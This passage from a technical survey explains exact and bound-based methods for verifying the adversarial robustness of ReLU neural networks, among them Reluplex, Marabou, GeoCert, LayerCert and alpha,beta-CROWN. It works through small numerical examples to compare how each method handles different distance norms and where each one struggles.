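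Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first neuron has input b₁ = x and output f₁, and the second has input b₂ = −x and output f₂. The task is to determine whether the network's output can lie between 0.5 and 1 for some x between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which also raises f₁ to 0.5 because the output equals f₁ + f₂. Now f₁ no longer equals ReLU(b₁), so Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5, which changes x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. The second neuron's output is still 0, as it should be, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex finds it without considering the neurons' on and off cases separately.

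Sometimes the repairs repeat in a cycle without reaching a solution. The implementation therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the problem in two when the count reaches five. The neuron is off in one subproblem (b ≤ 0) and on in the other (b ≥ 0). Because there are finitely many neurons to split, the search always ends with a correct answer if the arithmetic is exact.

Bounds can make splitting unnecessary. In Example A with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin, x₂ is at least −1, so neuron 1's pre-activation x₂ + 3 is at least 2 and the neuron is always on. The margin is therefore 1 + 0.5x₂ + f₂, where f₂ is the output of neuron 2. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the margin is at least 0.5. An adversarial example needs a margin of 0 or less, so this bound proves robustness without determining whether neuron 2 is on or off. FGP got stuck on the same network because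 it flipped neuron 2 and then used a formula that is wrong wherever that neuron is off.

When the bounds contradict each other after a split, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three at once instead of trying both halves of each.

These savings were large on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. For one property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, while a single network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Reluplex timed out on four more networks for the same property.

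The Reluplex paper also compares its solver with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not.

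Reluplex took longer to prove local robustness as the ball around the input grew. At one of the five inputs tested on an ACAS Xu network, it proved robustness in 6 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and in about four hours for a radius of 0.1. With a larger ball, the bounds leave more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

### What Marabou added

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a version that still splits ReLUs into cases but by default uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, between splits. DeepSoI replaces each constraint f = ReLU(b) with a simpler convex condition that allows extra values of f, then tries to reduce the total error across neurons to zero. The error for one neuron can be the smaller of f and f − b, which is zero exactly when f = ReLU(b), provided that f is at least 0 and at least b. If the total reaches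 zero, Marabou has found a solution to the original problem. Otherwise, it splits the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

Marabou recomputes bounds for the whole network each time it reaches a new case, using the layer structure that Reluplex's individual equations do not show. Tighter bounds fix more neurons as on or off, leaving fewer to split. Marabou records each split by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding equations. This alone cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. On 745 problems from four applications, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

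Researchers also continue to build on the original Reluplex algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for verifying convolutional networks. According to the paper, it is efficient because many ReLUs never need to be split.

### Why these solvers handle ℓ∞ but not ℓ2

Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, in which a variable may be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. The ℓ∞ ball fits this restriction, because it amounts to a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate:

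−ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε.

The ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, fits too. It needs an extra variable tᵢ for each coordinate, with −tᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ tᵢ and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε. The ℓ2 ball requires

(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)² ≤ ε²,

which multiplies variables by themselves. Fromherz and colleagues accordingly list both Reluplex and Marabou as tools that do not support ℓ2.

Marabou 2.0 still has this limit. It accepts products of two variables, so a user could write out the squares, but Wu and colleagues list such products as unsupported by the SMT engine that makes Marabou complete. Marabou can propagate bounds through them or pass a convex relaxation of them to Gurobi. Either method might prove that an input is robust, but it might also leave the question undecided.

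Another workaround is to verify the ℓ∞ ball with the same ε, since it contains the ℓ2 ball. This works for Example A at ε = 1. For images, it is a much stricter requirement than ℓ2 robustness, because with 784 pixels the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are 28 times as far from x as the surface of the ℓ2 ball.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a variable a for each ReLU that must equal 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation and y its output. Suppose that z stays between l and u throughout the ball, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities then encode y = ReLU(z):

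y ≥ 0,

y ≥ z,

y ≤ u·a,

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

In Example A with ε = 1, neuron 2 has the pre-activation z = x₁ − 0.6. Since x₁ lies between −1 and 1, the bounds are l = −1.6 and u = 0.4, and the inequalities become

y ≥ 0,

y ≥ x₁ − 0.6,

y ≤ 0.4a,

y ≤ x₁ − 0.6 + 1.6(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = x₁ − 0.6, and the first then requires x₁ to be at least 0.6. The third has no effect, because y cannot exceed 0.4. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, the second requires x₁ to be at most 0.6, and the fourth has no effect. Each value of a therefore gives one of the two linear pieces of the ReLU and the inputs on which it applies.

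Neuron 1's pre-activation lies between 2 and 4, so the program can set its output to x₂ + 3. Only an unstable neuron, one that could be either on or off within the ball according to the bounds, needs a variable a. The number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, which can be far smaller than the total.

A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting every a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program. If even this easier problem has no solution, the network is robust. Otherwise the solver picks an a with a fractional value, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process in each case. For Example A, the linear program already has no solution, because an adversarial example must satisfy 1 + 0.5x₂ + y ≤ 0, while x₂ is at least −1 and y is at least 0.

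The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but wide bounds make the linear program much weaker. When a can be fractional, neuron 2's output can be as high as 0.32 when its pre-activation is 0, although the correct output is 0. If the bounds were −16 and 4, the output could be as high as 3.2. Tightening the bounds before the main search can therefore be worth the time. Wu and colleagues credit Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake with two methods that Marabou now includes, one that tightens bounds with linear programs and another that uses mixed-integer programs.

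The ℓ2 norm changes the type of problem. To find the robustness radius, the solver minimises the distance from x to x′, subject to the ReLU inequalities and the condition that another class scores at least as high. In ℓ∞, it can minimise a single variable t with −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for each coordinate, so everything is linear. In ℓ2, it minimises

(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)².

Minimising the squared distance gives the same nearest point as minimising the distance and avoids the square root, but the objective is still quadratic. To check only whether the classifier is robust at a fixed ε, the squared distance is used as a constraint instead of the objective.

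The simplex method relies on a linear objective reaching its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed points, provided the set has corners and a minimum exists. A squared distance can reach its minimum away from the corners, as when x projects onto the interior of a facet, so each case in the search needs a method for quadratic programs. Jordan and colleagues note that mixed-integer verification extends to ℓ2 only if the solver can handle quadratic programs with linear constraints.

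### GeoCert: searching by exact distance

Like FGP, GeoCert (Jordan et al.) searches outwards from x through neighbouring activation regions, but it uses the exact distance to each facet. It needs no integer variables, because every neuron has a fixed state within a region.

```
GeoCert(network, x)
    visited ← {region of x}
    queue ← facets of x's region, with their distances from x
    loop
        take the nearest facet F from queue
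        if F is part of a decision boundary
            return the distance from x to F
        R ← the region on the other side of F
        if R is not in visited
            add R to visited
            add the facets of R, with their distances, to queue
```

Here the facets of a region include any pieces of decision boundary that cross it. The robustness radius is the distance from x to the first piece of decision boundary that GeoCert removes from the queue. If there were a nearer adversarial example, the straight segment from x to it would have to leave the explored regions through some facet in the queue. That facet would be even nearer to x, so GeoCert would have removed it first.

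Computing each distance means solving a convex program, an optimisation problem in which every local minimum is also global. For a facet on the hyperplane aᵀx′ = b, the ℓ2 program minimises the squared distance from x to x′, subject to aᵀx′ = b and the inequalities that define the region. For MNIST images and a network of 60 hidden neurons, this program has 784 unknowns and up to 59 inequalities, or more if the pixels must stay between 0 and 1. GeoCert may have to solve such a program for every neuron in every region it visits.

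GeoCert can skip many facets. Any known adversarial example gives an upper limit on the radius, and a facet farther away than this limit cannot affect the result. The distance to the hyperplane containing a facet is quick to compute and never exceeds the distance to the facet itself, so GeoCert can discard any facet whose hyperplane is beyond the limit. The limit shrinks whenever the search reaches a nearer piece of the decision boundary.

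### Why the regions fit together

GeoCert relies on the regions forming a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that meet share a complete face of each (a whole side, edge or corner). The squares of a chessboard meet this way, but the bricks in an ordinary wall do not, because the top of each brick touches parts of two bricks above it.

When the explored regions form a polyhedral complex, the outer boundary of the explored area consists of the facets that belong to only one explored region, so it has no more pieces than the regions have facets in total. But for polytopes that can overlap arbitrarily, Jordan and colleagues construct an example of k polytopes in n dimensions, each with only two sides, whose union has a boundary made of roughly kⁿ⁻¹ convex pieces.

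The proof that a ReLU network's regions meet face to face adds one layer at a time. The first layer's hyperplanes cut across the whole input space, so the regions they form meet face to face. A neuron in the second layer then cuts each of these regions along a flat surface. On the wall between two neighbouring regions, the first-layer neuron that switches there has a pre-activation of zero, so its output is zero whether it counts as on or off. Both regions therefore give the second-layer neuron the same value at every point of the wall, and the cuts on either side divide the wall in the same way. The same argument applies to every later layer.

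This is why, in the earlier three-neuron example of activation regions, the two pieces of neuron 3's boundary meet at (2, 1), on the line where neuron 2 switches.

### Solving Example A exactly

From the origin in Example A, GeoCert first takes out the facet x₁ = 0.6, at distance 0.6, and enters the region where both neurons are on. The decision boundary there lies on the line x₁ + 0.5x₂ = −0.4. FGP measured a distance of 0.358 to this line and could not tell whether the relevant part was within ε = 1. GeoCert finds the answer by solving a quadratic program:

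minimise x₁² + x₂²

subject to x₁ + 0.5x₂ = −0.4, x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ −3.

The equation gives x₂ = −0.8 − 2x₁. Substituting this into the objective leaves

5x₁² + 3.2x₁ + 0.64,

which has its minimum at x₁ = −0.32, the projection that FGP tested. This point violates x₁ ≥ 0.6. To the right of −0.32 the expression only increases, so the smallest allowed value is at x₁ = 0.6, where x₂ = −2. The squared distance is 0.36 + 4 = 4.36, and the distance is about 2.088.

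The decision boundary in this region is therefore more than 2ε away. The next-nearest facet in the queue is the piece of the decision boundary x₂ = −2 in the starting region, at distance 2. GeoCert returns 2 as the robustness radius, which proves that the network is robust at ε = 1.

### The Lipschitz potential

With distance as its priority, GeoCert has to visit every region that comes closer to x than the nearest adversarial example. Jordan and colleagues reduce this number by also taking the network's confidence into account. Let gⱼ(y) be the score of x's class minus the score of class j at a point y, and let Lⱼ be an upper bound on how fast gⱼ can change per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant). From y, an input must move at least gⱼ(y)/Lⱼ before class j can tie. The priority of a facet becomes the smallest value on the facet of

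φ(y) = ‖x − y‖ + minⱼ gⱼ(y)/Lⱼ.

The first term is the distance from x to y, and the second is a lower bound on the remaining distance from y to a decision boundary. On a decision boundary the second term is zero, so φ is the ordinary distance and GeoCert still returns the exact radius. The search order remains valid because φ never decreases along a straight line out from x, since each unit of movement adds one to the first term and subtracts at most one from the second.

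In Example A, the margin changes fastest when both neurons are on, at √1.25 ≈ 1.118 per unit of distance. On the facet x₁ = 0.6, φ is smallest at (0.6, −0.3), where it is about 1.43. Because this is greater than 1, GeoCert can certify the origin at ε = 1 without entering the second region. If the priority were distance alone, it would be 0.6 for this facet, and GeoCert would have to enter the second region.

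The potential gives GeoCert a lower bound on the radius before it crosses a facet. At the origin, φ is 1/1.118 ≈ 0.894, which is itself a certified radius. However, the minimum over several classes is not convex, so GeoCert may need a separate program for each class on every facet. A loose Lipschitz constant also makes the second term small, so the search order differs little from ordering by distance.

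### LayerCert: searching layer by layer

LayerCert, a method by Lim and colleagues, reduces the number and size of the programs by treating the layers separately. It starts with the larger regions formed by the first layer alone, which each later layer divides further.

The queue holds patterns for the first one or more layers, ordered by distance from x. When LayerCert takes out a pattern, it measures the distance to neighbours that differ in one neuron of the last layer covered. It also adds the next layer's pattern at the point of the current region nearest to x. LayerCert looks for a decision boundary in a pattern's region only once the pattern covers all the layers.

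In the three-neuron network, both methods measure the distance from (0, 0.5) to the facet on x₂ = 1. GeoCert's program includes the conditions x₁ ≥ −1 and 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 10, one for each of the other neurons. LayerCert's program includes only x₁ ≥ −1, because neuron 3 is in the second layer, which LayerCert does not use at this stage. In a deep network, LayerCert's programs for the early layers can leave out most of the neurons.

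LayerCert also avoids repeated work by computing only one distance per pattern, whereas GeoCert can reach the same unexplored region from several neighbours and compute a distance each time. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, this change accounted for only a small part of the improvement, and the layered search accounted for most of it.

The basic version of LayerCert provably never solves more programs than GeoCert. Each program that LayerCert solves can be matched with its own GeoCert program, which contains all of the LayerCert program's constraints and perhaps others. The theorem assumes that both methods order regions by the same convex distance function and that no activation region lies at exactly the same distance from x as the nearest adversarial example.

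The theorem doesn't cover GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential. This potential is not convex, and it lets GeoCert skip regions that basic LayerCert must visit. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell the digit 1 from 7, GeoCert solved an average of 488 linear programs per input in ℓ∞. Basic LayerCert solved 228, and GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential solved 183. The full version of LayerCert can also skip regions by computing safe bounds on the scores, which can exclude a large region along with all its subdivisions. Two variants that used such bounds to narrow the search area at the start solved 117.

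### What FGP drops from GeoCert

FGP keeps GeoCert's outward search and the quickly computed hyperplane distance that GeoCert uses to discard distant facets, but drops the convex program that GeoCert solves for the remaining facets. Dropping this program has separate effects on neurons and on decision boundaries.

For each neuron, GeoCert checks that the facet exists and computes its exact distance before crossing it. FGP crosses whenever the hyperplane is within ε, so it can visit regions outside the ball and activation patterns that no input produces.

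For a decision boundary, GeoCert finds the point nearest to x that lies in the region. FGP tests only the projection of x onto the whole hyperplane, and returns "unknown" if that point has the same class as x or has pixel values outside the allowed range.

FGP's yes-or-no version also drops GeoCert's strict ordering by distance. GeoCert needs that ordering so that the first decision boundary it takes from its queue is the nearest. The yes-or-no version only has to determine whether any adversarial example exists within ε, so it can process regions in batches.

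### Calling a solver only when FGP is stuck

Since FGP becomes inconclusive only at decision boundaries, a hybrid method can reserve the solver for them. Fromherz and colleagues suggest such a fallback but report no experiments with it. The change to FGP replaces the line that returns "unknown":

```
if C is a decision boundary
    p ← projection of x onto C
    if p has another class, or two classes tie at p
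        return not_robust
    d ← exact distance from x to the part of C
        inside the region where FGP computed it
    if d ≤ ε
        return not_robust
    otherwise continue with the queue
```

The solver computes d with the same quadratic program as GeoCert, and d is infinite if the boundary does not enter the region. A finite d comes with a point where the network's scores tie, so "not robust" is correct. If the queue empties, "robust" is also correct because, by the earlier proof, any adversarial example within ε would lead FGP to a region where the decision boundary passes through the ball, and the solver would have found it. Limits on pixel values are linear, so the program can include them and decide cases where FGP's projection is not a valid image.

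At the origin in Example A with ε = 1, the hybrid solves one quadratic program and obtains a distance of 2.088. This exceeds ε, so it rules out the boundary and returns "robust". GeoCert, limited to the same radius, solves two programs because it also needs the exact distance to the facet x₁ = 0.6. For the input (0.7, −1) at ε = 1.1, where FGP missed an adversarial example, the hybrid's program for the sloping boundary gives the corner (0.6, −2) at distance 1.005. This is less than ε, so the hybrid returns "not robust".

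The hybrid removes FGP's "unknown" answers, but like FGP it still visits regions that the ball doesn't reach. It may visit more of them than FGP does, because it continues past boundaries where FGP would have stopped. In the earlier example with 20 perpendicular hyperplanes at 0.48ε, the hybrid could visit all 1,048,576 regions, while GeoCert would need only the 6,196 that the ball reaches. A solver could check each region before the hybrid enters it, but that would require solving most of the programs that FGP was designed to avoid. The hybrid is therefore most promising when few hyperplanes are within ε and ambiguous boundaries are rare.

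ERAN, a verifier that computes safe bounds on the network's scores, has a similar complete mode, which checks the bounds first and calls a solver only for inputs they fail to certify. According to Fromherz and colleagues, it does not support ℓ2 either.

### Exact projection onto curved boundaries

Exact projection is also possible for some networks without linear regions. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* studies networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power d instead of applying a ReLU. The class scores are then polynomials, and the decision boundary between two classes is a curved surface h(x′) = 0, where h is the difference between their scores. At the point of a smooth boundary nearest to x, the step from x runs at right angles to the surface. This gives the equations

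x′ − x + λ∇h(x′) = 0 and h(x′) = 0,

where ∇h is the gradient of h and λ is an unknown number. With n inputs, there are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns.

The method solves the polynomial equations by homotopy continuation. It starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the target system, and tracks every solution along the way. This finds all isolated solutions, including complex ones. The method keeps the real solutions and takes the one nearest to x, then repeats the process for each of the other classes. The smallest of the resulting distances from x is the robustness radius, provided that the computation is feasible.

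The cost depends on the number of complex solutions, which is called the Euclidean distance degree. For a network with one hidden layer and typical weights, it is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹),

where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. A flat boundary has a degree of 1, so for a ReLU network the difficulty comes from the number of flat pieces. With squared activations, the degree is only 2m. With cubed activations it roughly doubles with each increase in m, and a network with 20 hidden neurons and at least as many inputs already has 3,145,725 solutions to track for each pair of classes.

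## Certification by linear bounds and branching

A verifier can certify an input by proving that the margin over every other class stays positive throughout the ball, without locating the decision boundary. A rough lower bound on the margin is enough if it is positive, and one calculation can give a bound that holds in every activation region, whereas FGP and GeoCert have to work through the regions one at a time. Bound-based verifiers compute the bound first and split the problem into cases only when the bound is not positive.

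### Interval bounds

The least expensive method of this kind, according to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, is interval bound propagation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron forward through the network. A weighted sum is smallest when every term with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every term with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the previous layer's outputs yⱼ lie between lⱼ and uⱼ, the next pre-activation is therefore at least

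b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive wⱼ) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative wⱼ).

Intervals of this kind gave the bound of 0.5 that certified Example A at ε = 1 without any splitting, where FGP returns "unknown".

They fail on a second small network, Example B, whose margin is

g(x₁, x₂) = 1.7 − ReLU(x₁ + 0.1) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.1).

Let x = (0, 0), with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1. Each pre-activation lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so each output lies between 0 and 1.1, and the interval bound on the margin is 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5. The margin is −0.5 only if both neurons output 1.1 at the same input. The only such input is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the ball.

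Interval bounds also don't account for cancellation between terms. The one-input network from the discussion of empty patterns has margin 1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x + 0.4), which never falls below 1. But at x = 0 with ε = 1, the interval lower bound is 1 + 0 − 1.4 = −0.4, because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

Looseness matters less if the network's training accounts for the bounds. De Palma reports that training networks directly on such bounds worked better with the loosest relaxations than with tighter ones, apparently because the loosest bounds change more smoothly with the weights. The resulting networks are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

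### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the connection between a neuron's input and its output. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, it allows any output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle. The two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the top side is the straight line between its endpoints. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.495 for either neuron of Example B. A mixed-integer solver starts from the same triangle when it lets a neuron's on-off variable take fractional values.

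A solver bounds the margin by minimising it subject to these inequalities and the network's linear equations. For an ℓ∞ ball this is a linear program, and an ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint. Stable neurons need no relaxation because they are already linear. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the bounds as relatively tight, but the solvers need a lot of computation on large networks and are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

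### Linear bounds in closed form

The solver becomes unnecessary if each neuron has just one lower line and one upper line. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin, which uses two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps the upper line but lets the lower one be αz for any α from 0 to 1. The best slope is usually 0 for a neuron whose range lies mostly below zero and 1 for a neuron whose range lies mostly above it. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) belongs to the same family, and Wang and colleagues list the two as a single method in their comparisons.

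The calculation runs backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by its lower line if its weight is positive, or by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the layer's own weights, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the input is left.

Every replacement can only lower the total, so the result is a linear function with

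g(x′) ≥ aᵀx′ + c for every x′ in the ball.

Hölder's inequality then gives the smallest value of the right-hand side over an ℓp ball:

aᵀx + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This bound is closely related to FGP's distance formula. It is positive exactly when aᵀx + c is positive and x is farther than ε from the hyperplane aᵀx′ + c = 0. CROWN measures the distance to one hyperplane, chosen so that the whole decision boundary within the ball lies on or beyond it.

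In Example B both ReLUs have negative weights, so both take their upper line, 0.55(z + 0.9). The margin is at least

1.7 − 0.55(x₁ + 1) − 0.55(x₂ + 1) = 0.6 − 0.55x₁ − 0.55x₂,

and the minimum over the ball is 0.6 − 0.55√2 ≈ −0.178. This is an improvement on −0.5, but it still leaves the input undecided.

On Example A, the bound succeeds if α is chosen well. Neuron 2 has a positive weight, so the bound uses its lower line, and the margin is at least 1 + 0.5x₂ + α(x₁ − 0.6). With α = 0, the minimum over the ball of radius 1 is 0.5, which is the exact minimum margin. With α = 1, the expression is 0.4 + x₁ + 0.5x₂, which also caused FGP to return "unknown", and its minimum is −0.718. In the one-input network, α = 0.7 makes the two x terms cancel and gives a bound of 0.65.

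The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier has to bound every unstable neuron in the earlier layers before it can bound the margin. Even so, Weng and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. Zhang and colleagues raised the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin with a similar amount of computation. Their method also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no flat regions for FGP to search.

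The procedure is a short sequence of matrix operations with a few comparisons, so it is easy to adapt. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, run it as an encrypted two-party computation that hides the input from the network's owner and the weights from the input's owner.

However, Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the ℓ1 robustness radius of a network with n neurons to within a factor of 0.99 ln n. A verifier that must decide every case therefore needs more than a fast bound.

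### Splitting Example B

Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate problems. The chosen neuron is linear in each, so its relaxation error disappears. In Example B the bounds come out as follows:

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.6 − 0.55x₁ − 0.55x₂ | −0.178 |
| Neuron 1 off | 1.15 − 0.55x₂ | 0.60 |
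| Neuron 1 on | 1.05 − x₁ − 0.55x₂ | −0.09 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1.6 − x₁ | 0.60 |
| Both on | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.086 |

The case with neuron 1 off is resolved without splitting on neuron 2. The case with neuron 1 on needs a second split, after which every remaining bound is positive and the input is certified.

FGP also certifies this input. The lines x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = −0.1 are both within ε of the input, so FGP visits all four patterns. The nearest decision boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, is at distance 1.061, so no decision boundary enters the queue. On a network this small, the two methods do about the same amount of work.

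The difference grows with the number of neurons. Suppose Example B had 20 inputs and 20 neurons, with margin

C − ReLU(x₁ + 0.1) − … − ReLU(x₂₀ + 0.1).

All 20 hyperplanes are 0.1 from the origin, so if the network is robust at ε = 1, FGP must visit all 1,048,576 patterns before certifying the input. The true minimum of the margin is C − 6.47, while the linear bound is C − 13.46. With C = 14, a single linear bound certifies the input. With C = 7, the linear bound is −6.46, and splitting one neuron at a time produces about 29,000 final cases before every bound is positive. That is less than 3% of the patterns FGP visits, but still a lot for 20 neurons. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, identify the number of unstable neurons as the main constraint on branch and bound, and they try to reduce the resulting error by replacing some ReLUs with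 linear functions.

### Adding the split constraints

The bounds in the table ignore the constraints that the splits place on the input. With neuron 1 off, x₁ has to be below −0.1, but the minimum of 0.60 occurs at (0, 1), where neuron 1 is on. Enforcing the constraint would raise this bound only to 0.603, but the omission can matter a great deal in other cases. *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 paper on verifying neural control systems, notes that a split may fail to tighten linear bounds at all, because the method bounds each neuron independently and does not pass the constraint on to the others.

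Older verifiers gave the constraints to a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN uses Lagrange multipliers instead. In a case where neuron z is on, z is at least 0, so for any β ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it. Where the neuron is off, z is at most 0, so adding βz cannot raise the margin either. The result is still a linear function of the input, so Hölder's inequality gives its minimum in closed form.

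Example A shows what this can achieve. Suppose a verifier has split neuron 2 and is looking at the case where both neurons are on. The margin there is 0.4 + x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the constraint is x₁ ≥ 0.6. With the multiplier, the bound is the minimum over the ball of

0.4 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ − 0.6),

which is 0.4 + 0.6β − √((1 − β)² + 0.25). At β = 0 this is −0.718. It rises to 0.5 at β = 1 and peaks at 0.6 when β = 1.375. The value 0.6 is the true minimum for this case, reached at (0.6, −0.8). One multiplier restores, without a solver, the condition x₁ ≥ 0.6 that FGP ignores on this pattern.

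Multipliers also deal with patterns that no input can produce. In the one-input network, FGP visits the pattern that requires x < −0.5 and x ≥ −0.4, where the formula for the margin is 0.6 − x. Giving both constraints the same multiplier yields

0.6 − x + β(x + 0.5) − β(x + 0.4) = 0.6 − x + 0.1β.

For x between −1 and 1 this is at least −0.4 + 0.1β, which grows without limit as β increases. This bound is positive at β = 5, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues use this property to prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete. Plain CROWN with branch and bound is incomplete because it cannot detect contradictory splits without a linear-programming solver.

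The verifier optimises the α's and β's by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, because every allowed setting gives a valid bound. If the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best setting gives the same bound as the linear program with split constraints. β-CROWN can get a tighter bound than that linear program by optimising the limits too.

### Complete verification on a graphics processor

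α,β-CROWN is the verifier built around these methods. It bounds many cases at the same time as one batch of matrix products. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts the number at thousands of subproblems, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, at tens of thousands when the verifier splits the input space instead of the neurons.

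Wang and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound verifiers on 100 ℓ∞ problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem. The older verifier, which used linear programming, took 2,368 seconds on average, examined 1,021 branches and timed out on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 branches and timed out on 6%. It examined roughly 2,250 branches a second, while the older verifier examined fewer than one every two seconds. Some of the gain is due to hardware, since the older verifier ran on an ordinary processor. A better splitting rule, which tries a few promising neurons and keeps the one that improves the bound most, cut β-CROWN's average time to 118 seconds.

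The original argument for FGP was that geometric projections are fast and constraint solvers are slow, but this contrast no longer describes the leading complete tools. The inner loop of α,β-CROWN consists of matrix products and dual norms, much like FGP's, yet the method is complete for ReLU networks.

α,β-CROWN still uses solvers for some problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the tool came first, reproduces its developers' description. According to that description, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with the quick bounds as a starting point, and some benchmarks require a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi. The tool can also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. The 2026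 description from Ladner and colleagues lists the same core of optimised linear bounds, split constraints, cutting planes and branching, with support for activation functions other than ReLU.

### Clip-and-Verify

A remaining weakness of this design is that most implementations compute the limits l and u on the hidden neurons only once, at the start, and reuse them throughout the search. These limits determine how tight every relaxation is, and each split could in principle narrow them. However, recomputing them for every case requires too much computation because hidden neurons vastly outnumber outputs.

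*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) updates them with less computation. A split or a failed bound already gives a linear condition on the input, which the verifier can use to cut away part of the input region. Relaxed clipping shrinks the surrounding box to the smallest one that still contains every input satisfying the condition.

Relaxed clipping certifies Example B without splitting. The first linear bound, 0.6 − 0.55(x₁ + x₂), is positive except where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.091, so any adversarial example must lie in that region. Neither coordinate can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.091. Both neurons are on throughout this smaller box, so the margin there is exactly 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, and its minimum over the ball is 0.086. Zhou and colleagues state their results for boxes, but the argument also applies to the ball because the ball lies inside the box.

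Complete clipping is more precise because it minimises a neuron's linear bound directly over the part of the box that satisfies the condition. With n inputs and one condition, this is a linear program in n unknowns, but its dual has only one unknown, a multiplier for the condition. The dual is piecewise linear with a single peak, which the verifier finds by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several conditions, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

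On a benchmark of control systems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it also left the fewest subproblems but was slower, taking 2,846 seconds in total against 1,166 for the best version of relaxed clipping. Its clearest gain was on a large problem about the stability of a flying drone, which it finished in about 29 hours. Neither the standard verifier nor relaxed clipping finished that problem within three days.

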